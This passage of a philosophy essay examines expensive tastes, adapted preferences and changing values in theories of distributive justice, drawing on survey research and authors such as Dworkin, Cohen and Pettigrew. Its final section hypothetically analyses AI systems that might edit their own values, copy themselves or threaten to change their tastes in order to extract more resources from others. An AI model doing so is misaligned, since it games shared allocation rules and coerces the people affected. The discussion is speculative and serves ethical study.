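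Jones and Smith, though, want the same vitamin and disagree only about a fact, whereas someone who thinks Alban Berg's music is better than bebop disagrees with her neighbours about what is worth wanting. Respondents also divided almost evenly over a simpler case, in which a father leaves $1,000 to two sons, neither of whom will ever learn what the other received. One is convinced that the estate is worth $1,200 and the other that it is worth $800. Of 62 respondents, 52% gave each son $500, and 48% gave the first $600 and the second $400, so that each would think he had half. These answers do not clearly support a general rule that other people should receive less to accommodate a person's convictions.

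### Control and talent in three countries

Schokkaert and Devooght (2003) tested the choice between luck and responsibility more directly in *Responsibility-sensitive fair compensation in different cultures*, using questionnaires given to students in Belgium, Burkina Faso and Indonesia. Control seemed to be an important factor in whether respondents held people responsible for a characteristic. This fits Cohen and Arneson better than Dworkin, who would leave people to bear the cost of unchosen tastes they endorse.

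But the students rejected full compensation for things people are not responsible for, and preferred rules that redistribute less. Many luck egalitarians could accept this preference as a compromise with other values, but it is hard to read as support for removing every unchosen disadvantage.

A large share of the students also wanted to penalise talented people who did not use their talents productively. Such a rule would disadvantage Arneson's surgeon, who wants to keep her hours free. Dworkin and Arneson both tried to protect people in her position, and neither would abandon that aim because of these answers.

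In *Allocating an indivisible good*, Schokkaert, Devooght and colleagues (2007) used another part of the same questionnaire to find out whether people accept the envy test. In their scenario, an aid organisation gives three farmers a plough that only one can use. John could produce an extra 120 kilograms with it, Peter 60 and Mark 30. Almost every student gave John the plough, and the students then said how he should share the extra harvest.

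If John pays the other two the same amount, Peter will not envy him as long as each payment is at least 20 kilograms. With less, Peter would rather have the plough and make the payments himself. John will not envy the others as long as each payment is at most 40 kilograms. A payment of 25 kilograms therefore avoids envy, and it gives Mark less than the 30 kilograms he could have produced with the plough. In a second case, Peter could produce 90 kilograms and Mark only 24. Payments must now be between 30 and 40 kilograms to avoid envy, so Mark receives more than the 24 kilograms he could have produced.

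A majority of the students supported the no-envy requirement, but the majority was small when the requirement conflicted with the idea that nobody should gain more than he could have made with the plough to himself. Support for Dworkin's test thus weakened when it rewarded someone for a resource he could make little use of. In the theory behind the example, the three numbers stand for how much each person values the good, so Mark can also represent someone who cares little for it.

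Responses also differed by country. Belgian students cared most about equal resources, students in Burkina Faso gave a lot of weight to innate capacities, and Indonesian students looked at what people produced. The emphasis on innate capacities is awkward for luck egalitarians, who regard inborn talent as a clear case of luck.

### Paying for a lost bet

Someone who cultivates a taste without knowing what it will cost in ten years is taking a risk. *Just Luck* (Cappelen, Konow and colleagues, 2010) studied whether people think others should share the losses from risky choices, using money instead of tastes. The researchers recruited 119 students at a Norwegian business school, of whom 78 had to choose between a safe sum and an even chance of 800 kroner or nothing. The safe sum was 400, 300, 200 or 25 kroner. The researchers then paired participants who had faced the same choice and pooled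 each pair's earnings.

The other 41 students divided the earnings of some of these pairs for a fixed fee, so they had nothing to gain from their decisions. Their role was roughly that of Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", which Konow (2003) discusses at the start of a review of theories of justice, *Which Is the Fairest One of All?* The students split the money equally in more than 40% of cases when a lucky risk-taker was paired with an unlucky one, but in only about 20% when a risk-taker was paired with someone who had taken the safe sum.

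The researchers estimated from all the participants' decisions that about 40% thought people should keep whatever their choices brought them, since everyone had the same options. About 30% favoured equal earnings in every case. The remaining 30% or so would share gains and losses between people who took the same risk, but not between people who made different choices. Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013) report the same main findings in the published version.

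The largest group of participants, though not a majority, agreed with Dworkin that gamblers should bear their losses. The results are closer to Arneson's stricter version of equal opportunity, which does not let a fair bet justify inequality between equally prudent people. They give less support to compensating Steve, who learned to love steak before its price rose. Harry, who kept his taste for hamburgers, resembles a participant who took the safe sum, and most people in the experiment would not make him pay for Steve's bad luck. The comparison is imperfect because the students knew the odds, while Steve may have had no reason to expect the price to rise.

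How much risk-takers would have given up by playing safe also made no difference. Unlucky risk-takers who met lucky ones received on average about 30% of the pair's money, whether they had turned down a fairly good safe sum or a nearly worthless one. Someone who thinks that people are less responsible for choices they could have avoided only by giving up a lot would expect more help in the second case. Knight's suggestion about convictions relies on a similar thought. The spectators showed no sign of reasoning this way, but the result does not refute Knight's suggestion, since giving up an even chance of 800 kroner is unlike acting against one's deepest beliefs.

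The students with money at stake split it equally in only about 20% of their decisions and kept everything in most of the others. The researchers could explain this by assuming that these students held the same views of fairness but were also self-interested. A claret lover's opinion of his own claim may likewise be poor evidence of what he would think fair between strangers.

### What popular judgments can support

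The results of the grapefruit study fit both Dworkin's contrast between the blind child and the playboy and Scanlon's claim about how people judge. Respondents cared about what kind of loss Smith suffered, and they treated the two cases differently even though the numbers were the same. But Cohen has another explanation. People may refuse to compensate Smith for his taste because they assume he could change it, while he obviously cannot change his metabolism. Schokkaert and Devooght's finding that control matters makes this plausible.

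Yaari and Bar-Hillel did not say how their Smith acquired his tastes, so their results are compatible with either explanation. An experiment could separate the two by varying whether Smith was born with a poor metabolism or knowingly ruined it, and whether he grew up with an expensive taste or trained himself to have it. If respondents helped the man who grew up with his taste almost as much as the man born with a poor metabolism, that would support Cohen. If they refused to help either man with an expensive taste, Scanlon would better describe what people think.

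Rawls refused to reward effort, but *Moral Intuitions and Economic Models of Distributive Justice* (Schokkaert and Overlaet, 1989) found that respondents considered differences in effort the main justification for unequal shares in production. Rawls could reply that he never claimed to describe popular opinion about pay. Cohen's appeals are harder to test. When he said that egalitarians would give medicine to the man with painful arms, he was describing people who already care about equality, and many students in a business or law class do not.

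Yaari and Bar-Hillel defended the use of surveys by appealing to Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which we revise principles and judgments in light of each other until they fit. They thought moral judgments should count as evidence for or against a theory, but accepted that we may eventually have to keep the theory and reject some of the judgments. Respondents who chose in five minutes at the end of an examination had little chance to revise their judgments. But 44 economists and graduate students had several weeks to think about the question on vitamin beliefs, and more than half still chose to make the men equal according to what the men themselves believed.

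Schokkaert and Overlaet argued that formal theories of justice cannot neglect such intuitions. Schokkaert and colleagues were more cautious, treating surveys as a way to discover what theories have left out and not as a substitute for careful argument. This view is more defensible, partly because respondents disagree. *Responsibility-Sensitive Fair Compensation in Different Cultures* (1999), an earlier version of the paper on compensation, reports that most of the Indonesian students accepted the Pareto principle, which favours changes that benefit some people and harm nobody. Students in Belgium and Burkina Faso decisively rejected it. The number of people who hold a view cannot tell us whether it is right, so the survey could not have settled the question even if all three groups had agreed.

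Real claimants are also harder to classify than Jones and Smith. Yaari and Bar-Hillel ask whether the expensive materials of Dworkin's sculptor are a need, a taste or a matter of productivity. Respondents might give him very different amounts depending on which word the question used, and a judge would still have to decide which word was accurate.

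## Whether original or acquired preferences should set the share

Jones and Smith's tastes stayed the same in the grapefruit study, but real people's tastes change, sometimes completely. Anyone who bases a person's share partly on her preferences must therefore decide whether to use her earlier or later ones, and this choice can double or halve the share.

Jude, Dworkin's convert to bullfighting, is a clearer test than Louis because even with his new taste he needs less money than most people. Suppose most people need £20,000 a year to reach an ordinary level of welfare, and have exactly that. Jude used to need £8,000, but now that he travels to Spain he needs £14,000.

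### What Jude should get

On these figures, Jude gets £8,000 under equal opportunity for welfare and the full £20,000 under Dworkin's view. Cohen's compromise pays for his trip to Spain but gives him less than the normal share, so he gets between £14,000 and £20,000.

This seems to conflict with Cohen's rule that nobody else should pay for a taste someone chose to develop. The conflict disappears if we consider Jude before his tastes changed. On £8,000 he had as much welfare as anyone but £12,000 less money, and Cohen counted a shortage of resources as a disadvantage in its own right. Jude therefore already had a claim to more than £8,000. If we set his share halfway between the £8,000 he needed then and the normal £20,000, he gets £14,000, and he can spend the extra £6,000 on bullfights or anything else.

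The same calculation with Jude's present tastes gives £17,000, halfway between £14,000 and £20,000. His neighbours would then pay him £3,000 a year more because he had taken up an expensive interest, which Cohen's rule forbids. To be consistent, Cohen has to set Jude's share by his original preferences. Cohen's remark about Jude's "fortunate high ability" to get welfare out of resources doesn't make clear whether he meant Jude's ability before or after his tastes changed.

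Cohen's theory gives no reason to split the difference, and other weightings would give Jude £10,000 or £18,000. Cohen was right to be uneasy about his compromise, because anyone free to choose a figure between two rival answers can find one that looks reasonable. He hoped someone would find a more basic measure underlying both resources and welfare.

### Five possible baselines

Two other people show what else depends on the choice between original and acquired preferences. Louis needed £20,000 before he trained himself to love claret and needs £40,000 now. Like Jude, he changed in his twenties. Rosa, at twelve, wanted to be a vet and live as other people do, which would have cost the usual £20,000. Her parents kept her at home to look after her brothers, and by fifteen she no longer wanted any other life. Today she is content on £8,000.

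The table shows what each of them would need to reach ordinary welfare by five standards, or the normal share if preferences do not count. It does not include the effect on everyone else's share.

| Preferences that set the share | Jude | Louis | Rosa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | £14,000 | £40,000 | £8,000 |
| Those held before the change | £8,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Those held at eighteen | £8,000 | £20,000 | £8,000 |
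| Those the person would endorse on informed reflection | £14,000 if he would still love bullfights, otherwise £8,000 | £40,000 if he would still love claret, otherwise £20,000 | £20,000, if she would want her old ambitions back |
| None | £20,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 |

An advantage of using present preferences is that the share depends on what the person who has to live on it wants now. Officials also don't have to investigate her past. But Louis's neighbours must pay for his training, and Rosa gets less than half as much as other people because she expects so little.

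Using the preferences people had before the change gives better results for Rosa and for Louis's neighbours. But it is unjust to people who have learned something since, and those earlier preferences are hard to identify in someone who changed gradually or several times. Using preferences from a fixed date, such as the start of adulthood, where Arneson begins measuring people's opportunities, removes that difficulty. It also avoids holding people responsible for tastes they acquired as children. But Rosa had already given up by eighteen, so this baseline treats the results of her upbringing as her own ambitions.

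Basing shares on the preferences people would have after informed reflection would help Rosa if she recovered her ambitions once she understood what she had missed. It would protect Louis's neighbours less, since he may know all about claret and still love it. Leaving preferences out altogether protects both Rosa and the neighbours, but it disadvantages people like Paul, the frustrated photographer, who never chose the taste that makes an ordinary share inadequate for them.

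### People who have learned to want little

The social theorist Jon Elster examined cases like Rosa's in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable in which a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster argued that satisfying people's wants is a poor standard of justice if they want only what they have learned they can get. Rosa's contentment then partly reflects the injustice that a judge is trying to measure.

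Sen's examples included landless labourers and wives in oppressive households, who learn to take pleasure in small comforts. Setting shares by present preferences would also favour people with high expectations. Prospect's *Sovereign Virtue*, a review of Dworkin's book, repeats Sen's observation that upbringing generally teaches men to expect more from life than women do, so men need more resources to be satisfied. A society could therefore raise its daughters to expect less and then give its sons more money in the name of equality.

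Elster objected to only some of the ways people adjust their wants to their circumstances. He distinguished unconscious adaptation from what he called character planning, in which someone deliberately shapes her own desires, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. The fox comes to dislike the grapes out of frustration, not by choice. Elster also thought that unconscious adaptation tends to make people belittle what they cannot have, while character planning tends to help them appreciate what they can have.

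Rawls relied on something like character planning when he asked citizens to fit their wants to the income they could expect. Cohen likewise noted that people can get more of what they want by cultivating preferences that are easier to satisfy. Equality of welfare would discourage this. If Ruth trains herself to live happily on £12,000, a society that equalises welfare according to people's present preferences will take away the £8,000 she no longer needs. It seems fairer to let her keep the benefit of her effort.

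Elster's contrast therefore helps us decide whether a preference is the person's own, but it doesn't settle what she should get. Suppose Rosa had seen at fifteen that she would never leave home and had deliberately taught herself to enjoy housework. She would be a character planner, and perhaps an admirable one, but she would have needed the plan only because her parents had taken away the alternatives.

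An equal share of resources does better, because Rosa gets £20,000 however little she wants. But adapted preferences still affect what other people's money will buy. In the earlier auction, one islander wanted claret and the other two wanted bread. Suppose one of the bread lovers would have liked claret too, but grew up hearing that wine was not for people like her. Because she bids only for bread, the claret lover gets 30 bottles instead of 15, while the other bread lover gets 30 loaves instead of 60. Her unfair upbringing has changed what the other two receive, even though nobody envies anyone else's bundle.

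Dworkin later required that people be free to form and examine their preferences before the bidding starts. This condition is sensible, but it means even a resource egalitarian has to ask, at least in general terms, how people came by their tastes.

Present preferences may also depend on the judge's decision. If the judge pays for Rosa to train as a vet, Rosa may come to want a life that costs £20,000 and be glad of the money. If the judge refuses, Rosa may remain content with £8,000. Either decision would then appear correct once the judge had made it. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes the opposite problem, in which someone knows that he will prefer to be single if he marries and to be married if he stays single, so his later preferences will count against whatever he does. Bykvist's difficulty is to find a stable standard of well-being when the preferences meant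 to provide it keep changing.

### Later values that may be better founded

Setting shares by the preferences people held before a change would help Rosa, but it would be a strange way to treat someone who has changed for good reasons. A man who left school unable to read may have had no interest in books. If he learns to read at thirty, his old preferences reflect only what he could not yet appreciate. It would be perverse for a state to teach him to read and then set his share by those old preferences.

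Moral learning raises the same problem. Hanna always bought the cheapest meat and eggs, until she found out how the farms treated their animals. Her food now costs £1,000 a year more. She thinks her former preference was a mistake, and she doesn't regard the new one as a taste for luxury that she has grown used to. Measuring her welfare by her former preference would mean counting cheap meat as a benefit to her, even though she now refuses to eat it.

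Dworkin used a similar thought against equality of welfare. *The Role of Welfare in an Egalitarian Metric*, a thesis on his argument, discusses a version of Louis who measures his welfare by the overall success of his life. If Louis believes his old life was as good as everyone else's, he is asking for more than they have. But if he has concluded that it was worth much less than he thought, he is asking only for what society would have given him, in Dworkin's words, "if he had been able to see more clearly then".

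If Louis had understood his own values when society first divided its resources, equality of success would have given him a larger share. Refusing him more now would make his share depend on how early he happened to understand them. Someone who believes in equal success has no obvious answer to this objection. Dworkin would have refused him the extra resources at either time. The argument gives a welfare egalitarian reason not to fix people's shares by their original preferences, but it does not show that anyone should pay for Louis's later ones.

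Sometimes it is unclear whether a person's values have changed. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) compares two dying people who ask for a priest. Bill has been an atheist all his life and has always valued facing death without religious comfort, but in his last minutes he is terrified. Pettigrew suspects that fear has tempted Bill to act against values he still holds. Brenda was also an atheist, but she converted on a trip to the Vatican after Michelangelo's *Pietà* moved her deeply. She is fatally injured on the way home, and her request for a priest in hospital reflects values that are her own, though only days old.

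Few people would refuse Brenda a priest because she had been an atheist for most of her life. Whether others should fund an expensive pilgrimage if she recovers is a separate question. We can learn from her acquired values what she would now be missing, but we need a further argument to decide who should pay for it. Similarly, we can accept that cheap meat is no longer any use to Hanna without assuming that her neighbours must cover the extra £1,000.

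Later values are not always wiser. People who think that our preferences track objective values often ignore past preferences, because they assume the present ones already incorporate whatever was worth keeping. Pettigrew describes this reasoning, though he does not share the view of value behind it. The assumption is plausible for Hanna, who knows everything she knew before and more. But Rosa's preferences changed because she lost hope, so we have no reason to think that they incorporate anything worth keeping from her old ambitions.

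Elster suggested a way to tell adaptation from learning. If a preference changed only through adaptation, it should change back when the lost options return, while someone who has learned from experience should keep her new preference. The test would probably work for Rosa if the chance to train came soon enough, but not for Louis, whose taste for claret may be permanent even if he no longer sees any merit in it.

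Asking what people would endorse on reflection may not avoid these difficulties, because people can want preferences they don't have. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values seriousness in his work and conversation but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. If officials gave him the share that suits the man he would like to become, they would overrule what he cares about now. Pettigrew rejects theories that give such higher-order wishes a veto over a person's other values. Giang could reasonably ask for help in changing, but until he changes, he has to live with his present tastes.

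The bull's suffering could be a reason not to count Jude's enjoyment of bullfighting, whatever the taste costs and however he came to have it. Cohen thought that pleasure in discriminating against other people should carry no weight in justice, and that a welfare egalitarian could respond by counting only inoffensive welfare. If pleasure in bullfighting is offensive in the same way, Jude would have no claim based on it even if he had loved bullfighting since childhood.

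### Fresh starts

Rosa and Hanna do not want their old preferences to set their shares, at least as things stand. Other people regret what they did while they held their old preferences. Suppose Ned and Ella each receive £100,000 at twenty. By forty, Ned has spent £80,000 and Ella has spent £50,000. Ned enjoyed himself and knew what he was doing, but he now cares about security and wishes he had lived as Ella did.

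Ned has no complaint if we judge by his original preferences, since he could have saved as much as Ella and preferred not to. But he would now gladly exchange his whole history for hers, so the result of Dworkin's envy test depends on whether we use his original or present preferences. In a chapter called *Fresh starts*, Fleurbaey asks whether people like Ned should bear the consequences of their choices just as they would if they were still happy with those choices.

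A complete fresh start would pool the £70,000 they have left and give each of them £35,000, so Ella would lose £15,000. Counting what they have already spent, Ned would have £115,000 over his life and Ella would have £85,000, although they began with the same amount and only she saved half of it.

Many people would say that this rewards imprudence. *Freedom with forgiveness* (2005) takes up the objection by comparing a regretful spendthrift with people who have always been frugal and would be taxed to help him. Fleurbaey argues that being able to change one's mind is an important freedom. Ella benefited from that freedom too, because she might have been the one whose values changed. On this view, her £15,000 is something like a premium for insurance she turned out not to need.

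This is a reasonable defence of some insurance, but hardly of this much. If twenty-year-olds could insure against later regret, few would want a policy that took almost a third of their savings to give someone else a second chance. Ella also went without things in her twenties and thirties to be secure later. Asking her to help Ned retrain or stay out of poverty would be easier to justify than asking her to restore him to her level.

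The reason for Ned's regret also matters. *Fresh starts* distinguishes between regret that comes from learning something new and regret that comes from a change in preferences. If Ned had believed his work would provide a pension and then discovered that it didn't, Cohen and Arneson would both think he had more cause to complain. The case is harder if Ned had all the facts and came to want different things. A luck egalitarian would leave him with £20,000, whereas Fleurbaey thinks he may still have a claim to a fresh start.

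Fleurbaey's idea also helps with the case in which Louis grew sick of claret but could not enjoy anything cheaper. A supporter of fresh starts would say that he should not have to live forever with a decision he now rejects. That is a good reason to pay for modest training that would let him enjoy beer, but a poor reason to pay for the claret, since he no longer wants to need it.

Fresh starts give people a reason to save less, and some may falsely claim to regret their choices. *Freedom with forgiveness* finds that even when people can misrepresent their preferences, forgiving policies differ significantly from unforgiving ones. The best policy in Fleurbaey's analysis also restricts what people can do early in life, for example through compulsory saving. If everyone had to keep £30,000 until forty, Ned could have spent only £70,000. A complete fresh start would then leave him and Ella with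 £40,000 each, so she would lose £10,000 instead of £15,000.

Compulsory saving shifts part of the burden onto people who would never have regretted spending their money. Someone who wants to travel while he is young, and would be content with very little afterwards, has to keep £30,000 for a time he cares less about. He might reasonably object that the state is restricting him because other people change their minds.

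### Weighing a person's past against her present

Pettigrew suggests counting both a person's earlier and later preferences. He treats a person as a kind of group whose members are her past, present and future selves, and thinks she should make decisions using a weighted average of what they all value. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a blog post on the same idea, the present self holds the power to decide for the group but must eventually pass it on.

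One of Pettigrew's examples is Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band and express emotions through music. Two weeks ago she lost all interest in this and became devoted to particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join their band and a university offers her a place to study physics. Suppose her past selves would give the band 10 points and physics 2, while her present self gives the band 3 and physics 9. If her past selves have weight w and her present self has the rest, the two options score as follows:

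- Band: 10w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 7w
- Physics: 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

She should choose the band if w, the weight on the past, is greater than 3/7 (about 43%), and physics if it is smaller. The full method also includes how likely each outcome is and what her future selves will value. It requires a common scale for the satisfactions of her different selves, so Arrow's problem of comparing different people also arises within a single life.

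Pettigrew finds few rules that fix the weights. He thinks people may reasonably give more weight to selves they share more memories, beliefs and values with, which would usually favour recent selves over distant ones. This could help Ned, who may feel little connection with the younger self who spent the money. But if that is a reason to free him from his younger self's debts, it also weakens his claim to what his younger self left unspent.

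Some philosophers give past preferences no weight. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for someone to decide what to do partly on the basis of what he wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew answers with the example of Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up much of her own time to educate her and hoped that she would go to university. Roshni is leaning slightly against going. She could quite reasonably let her grandmother's hopes tip the balance, even though her grandmother will never know. Blandine's earlier selves also made sacrifices for her, staying in to practise and study while their friends went out, and without those sacrifices she would not have a place to study physics.

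Pettigrew concludes that someone who has justly benefited from her past selves' sacrifices must give their preferences some weight. The obligation is stronger when they gave up more. It doesn't arise if the benefit was unjust, or if they acted in the hope of repayment, since they were then investing rather than making a sacrifice. If Blandine's younger self studied only to secure a career in music, Blandine owes her nothing on this account. If her younger self studied to give her a real choice, Blandine should at least consider the band.

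This is advice to Blandine about her own life, and a judge cannot simply use it to divide resources between people. Weighting Louis's old and new tastes equally would give him £30,000, but his neighbours never agreed to pay half the cost of his switch to claret. Blandine's debt to her earlier selves also gives her neighbours no reason to buy her a guitar, since they did not benefit from her evenings at home.

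Rosa's case is different, because other people did benefit from what happened to her. Pettigrew also argues that people who have benefited from a harm to someone else should give some weight to that person's preferences. Rosa's brothers could stay at school because she looked after the house, so they have reason to care about what she wanted at twelve, even if she says now that she is perfectly happy.

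## Changing one's own values to receive more, in people and in AI systems

Louis, Jude and Hanna changed their tastes for reasons unrelated to how society would respond. But if a person's share depends on what she wants, she could also change what she wants in order to get a larger share. If society paid for Louis's claret, many other people might learn to love claret too.

### Why anyone would choose an expensive taste

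Kaplow (2006), in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, asked why anyone would choose to acquire an expensive taste. In the technical sense, a taste is expensive if it leaves a person less satisfied with the same money, which is why Kaplow called the choice "prima facie irrational". A liking for things with high prices does not always meet this definition. If one person buys something for $5 and another prefers something that costs $10 but gives him twice the benefit, they are equally well off on the same income, so the second person's taste is not expensive.

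Kaplow noted that many writers who discuss expensive tastes never explain why anyone would choose to cultivate one. Cohen, for example, thought people might have reasons but didn't describe any. In the everyday sense of "expensive taste", the motive is obvious, because a person who learns about good wine expects to enjoy it. But if she enjoys it enough to justify the price, her taste is not expensive in the technical sense. Kaplow also considered other explanations, including several that Dworkin had mentioned but set aside to concentrate on Louis. People may pick up a taste carelessly or on a whim, wrongly think it will make them better off, or perversely choose it knowing that it won't.

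These explanations matter because the case against compensation usually assumes a voluntary and rational choice. Someone who misjudged how a taste would affect her life is more like an accident victim than like Louis.

Compensation does not give people much reason to seek out expensive tastes either. Kaplow pointed out that a person would lose by acquiring one unless society fully equalised welfare, in which case she would be indifferent. He thought compensation was more likely to make people careless, as other insurance can, and to weaken their reasons for learning to like cheap things.

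This is reassuring about people who want to be satisfied, but less so about someone who wants resources for another purpose and might accept being harder to satisfy if it made her richer.

### What a change earns under three rules

Suppose two agents divide a resource of size 1, and each gets one unit of satisfaction from each unit of the resource. If they must be equally satisfied, each gets half. One agent then changes so that it gets only half as much satisfaction from each unit. It now needs twice as much as the other, so its share rises to 2/3 while its satisfaction falls to 1/3.

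A rule that maximises total satisfaction rewards the opposite change, because it gives everything to whichever agent gets more satisfaction from each unit. The table assumes this rule divides the resource evenly when the two agents are tied. Each entry shows the share received by the agent that may change, followed by that agent's satisfaction.

| Rule | No change | Halves its satisfaction per unit | Doubles its satisfaction per unit |
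|---|---|---|---|
| Equal satisfaction | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| Largest total satisfaction | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Equal split | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/4 | 1/2, 1 |

The second row is less extreme if each extra unit of resources brings less satisfaction than the last. If satisfaction depends on the square root of the share, an agent that doubles the satisfaction it gets from any given share receives 4/5 of the resource, and one that halves it receives 1/5. An equal split stays the same after either change.

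Under all three rules, an agent that cares about its own satisfaction should become easier to please. Becoming harder to please can be worthwhile only if we judge the result by the agent's original values, and only if the changed agent still spends the resource on what it originally valued. Suppose the agent wants trees on a bare hillside, and it changes so that it needs two new trees to be as pleased as it used to be with one. Its share of the resource rises from half to two-thirds, so it plants more trees, and by its original values the change is a success. If it also acquires other interests, it has to spend more than three-quarters of its larger share on trees to plant more than it could have with half the resource.

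The agent loses less satisfaction in a larger group. If a thousand agents have one unit each and one of them makes the same change, its share rises to about 1.998 units, and everyone's satisfaction falls from 1 to 0.999. The agent has to spend only a little more than half its share on trees. But if all thousand make the change, each gets one unit again and is half as satisfied as before, and the hillside has no more trees than it would have had otherwise.

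Human beings would find this strategy difficult, because a change in values that gets someone a larger share usually also changes what they spend it on. A man who trains himself to need claret will probably spend his extra money on claret and none of it on his old cause. He could keep supporting the cause only by resisting the taste he worked to acquire.

### What might be different about AI systems

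Developers already decide what to train an AI system to do, and they might one day be able to edit its values easily, or let the system edit them itself. The system could then make itself harder to satisfy without changing its other aims.

This change would be hard to detect because, as Arrow pointed out, choices do not reveal how much satisfaction someone gets. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) describes a similar problem for comparing the strength of preferences in AI systems. In the standard theory of choice under risk, we can multiply all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number without changing anything it would choose. The tree planter could therefore halve its satisfaction and keep planting exactly as before.

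If an AI system's satisfaction is only a number that summarises its choices, nothing real has changed and nobody should compensate the system. If satisfaction also includes something like felt frustration, the loss may be real, but the system's choices will not show it. A judge comparing satisfactions would need evidence about the system's internal workings and a theory for interpreting it.

So far this is conjecture. Shulman and Bostrom discuss minds that might exist and do not report any system changing its values to claim more. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) collected forecasts from 67 people with expertise in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related subjects. The median participant gave a 20% chance that computer systems capable of subjective experience would exist by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2050. Some participants thought that such systems might have good lives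 partly because they could modify themselves, which would mean needing fewer resources to live well.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important. They also report that the AI company Anthropic has begun to assess the welfare of its models and publish the results. We cannot infer from this whether the models have any welfare, let alone whether they would alter it for gain.

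### Minds that are easy to please

Shulman and Bostrom are mainly concerned with minds that would need very little. They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The idea comes from Nozick's "utility monster", which gains so much from every sacrifice that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone else to it. They distinguish super-beneficiaries from beings with superhuman moral status, whose interests would count for more even if those interests were no stronger than ours.

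Engineers could make a super-beneficiary by giving an AI system preferences that are very easy to satisfy. It might want there to be at least fourteen stars, or want someone to press a certain red button at least once. Some theories of well-being would exclude such preferences as unreasonable, or would count a preference only if its holder endorses it or it has some connection with feelings. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could meet most of these conditions by building systems that want knowledge, friendship and achievement, and supplying all three in virtual reality using few resources.

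They are more cautious about preferences of superhuman strength. Giving each agent equal influence would put everyone's preferences on a common scale and mostly rule out claims to such preferences, but a digital thermostat might then count for as much as a person. Weighting agents by their bargaining power instead comes close to "might makes right". *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post written for Arb Research, objects that the paper offers little argument that stronger-than-human preferences are possible.

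Human beings would have expensive tastes compared with digital minds that could live on far less energy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one person alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, so a person would need 120 times as much energy as a digital mind to live for the same length of time. If one human and one digital mind shared a fixed supply of energy, equal lifespans would require giving the human more than 99% of it, while a rule that maximised total years of life would give the human none.

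The two authors therefore worry about a universal basic income. If digital minds multiplied and everyone received the same amount, the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive. If officials instead sent money wherever it bought the most benefit, nearly all of it would go to the digital minds.

The post for Arb Research replies that treating people without discrimination does not require paying them the same. Many countries give disabled people extra support, and few people consider this unfair. The reply seems right to me about food and shelter, because a human who needs to eat is more like Arrow's haemophiliac than his wine drinker. But the argument would not support paying people enough to be as *happy* as a mind that needs only a red button.

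Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Someone who cares only about total welfare would lose almost nothing by it. They think humans might still do more than 90% as well as if they had everything, because an economy run by digital minds could be so much larger than ours. According to the post, this does not follow from growth alone and presumably relies on extra wealth mattering less to people the richer they are. Shulman and Bostrom defend protecting humans by comparing them with other minorities who are costly to support, including disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. Of these, the royal family looks closest to Dworkin's example of a playboy with expensive tastes.

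Most participants in Caviola and Saad's survey doubted that super-beneficiaries would account for much of the welfare of digital minds within ten years of the first digital mind. For this question, a being counted as a super-beneficiary only if it had more than a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare.

### Equal shares and market prices

People don't receive more under Rawls's measure by becoming harder to please, because it doesn't count satisfaction. His reasons for holding people accountable for their wants might also apply unusually well to a mind that can edit its own. Some people try hard to fit their wants to their means and fail, but a system that could revise its wants in a moment would not have that excuse, provided it had the capacities Rawls required of a citizen.

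But agents can manipulate equal shares in a different way if they can copy themselves. Suppose one of our two agents makes a copy of itself, and the resource is then split equally among the three. The agent and its copy together get 2/3, the same share the agent could have got under equal satisfaction by becoming harder to please. Copying is also safer, because the copy starts with the original values and has no new tastes to distract it.

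Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who duplicates himself might have to share his voting power with the copies. Applying the same rule to resources would remove the gain from copying oneself, but it would leave each copy with less than an ordinary share, even though the copy did not ask to exist. Society could instead limit who makes copies. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with a world where people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, and they think such a society would soon restrict reproduction.

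Dworkin's auction fixes what each bidder can spend, so a new taste does not bring anyone more money. It does change prices, and Kaplow notes that a taste can become more or less expensive as more people share it. An AI system that could choose its tastes would benefit from wanting goods that others did not want. This seems harmless, and even helpful, since those goods might otherwise go to waste.

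Threatening to change one's tastes is more troubling. In the earlier example, three islanders have 100 shells each, and one gets 30 bottles of claret while the other two get 30 loaves of bread each. Now one of the bread lovers can edit its tastes, and it threatens to start wanting claret unless the claret lover pays it 50 shells. He pays, because he would lose half his wine if the threat were carried out. He can still buy all 30 bottles with his remaining shells, since nobody else bids for them. The bread lover who made the threat now has 150 shells and gets 36 loaves, while the other gets only 24.

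The other bread lover has lost six loaves to a threat that was not aimed at him, and he envies the editor's bundle. Dworkin could ban such payments, but he allows people to spend their shares as they like, and someone might honestly pay a neighbour to keep a cheaper taste that the neighbour was about to give up. To tell that bargain from extortion, officials have to know what the neighbour would have wanted if nobody had paid.

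### Choice and endorsement in an editable mind

On Cohen's 1989 view, the tree planter gets nothing extra, because it chose to become harder to satisfy and knew what would follow. This is the right result, but his rule is harsher on other AI systems. He thought someone with an unchosen expensive taste could ask only for the cost of unlearning it, if that was less than the cost of compensation. If editing a system's tastes cost almost nothing, the system would hardly ever have a claim based on them, even if it had done nothing to acquire them.

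Arneson's theory might leave an editable mind with even less. He made allowance for habits that will not change, but such a mind might have none. It could make itself delighted with almost nothing, so it would have excellent opportunities for welfare on a tiny share of resources. If it kept its present aims and was therefore miserable, Arneson would have to treat its misery as the result of its own choice.

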